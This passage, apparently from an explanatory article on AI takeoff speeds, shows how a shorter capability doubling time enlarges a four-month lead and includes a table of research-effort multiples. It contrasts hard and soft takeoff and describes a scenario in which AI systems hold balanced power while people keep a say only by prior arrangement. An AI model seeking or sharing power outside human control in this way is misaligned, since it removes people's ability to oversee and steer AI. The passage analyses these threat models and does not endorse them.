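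A shorter doubling time also makes the same lead in months a larger advantage. The mid-2026 update cites an estimate that the best Chinese models were about four months behind the best American ones on Epoch AI's index. If a rival follows the leader's path four months later, the leader is ahead at any moment by however much it has grown in the past four months.

| Doubling time | Leader's research effort as a multiple of the rival's |
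|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.5 |
| 3.6 months | 2.2 |
| 1 month | 16 |
| 11.4 days | About 1,600 |

At today's pace, a rival four months behind still has considerable influence. In a much faster takeoff, the leader might be able to act before the rival could respond, unless both were already near a ceiling. According to the Astral Codex Ten essay, whoever built the first such AI would therefore largely control the outcome of a hard takeoff, while many companies and governments would shape a soft one and few could do much to steer it alone.

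Tomasik thinks a slow takeoff might produce many AI systems of similar ability that keep one another in check, at least for a while. Power would then be balanced among these systems and whoever controls them, and people would keep a say only if they had arranged for it before AI outpaced them.
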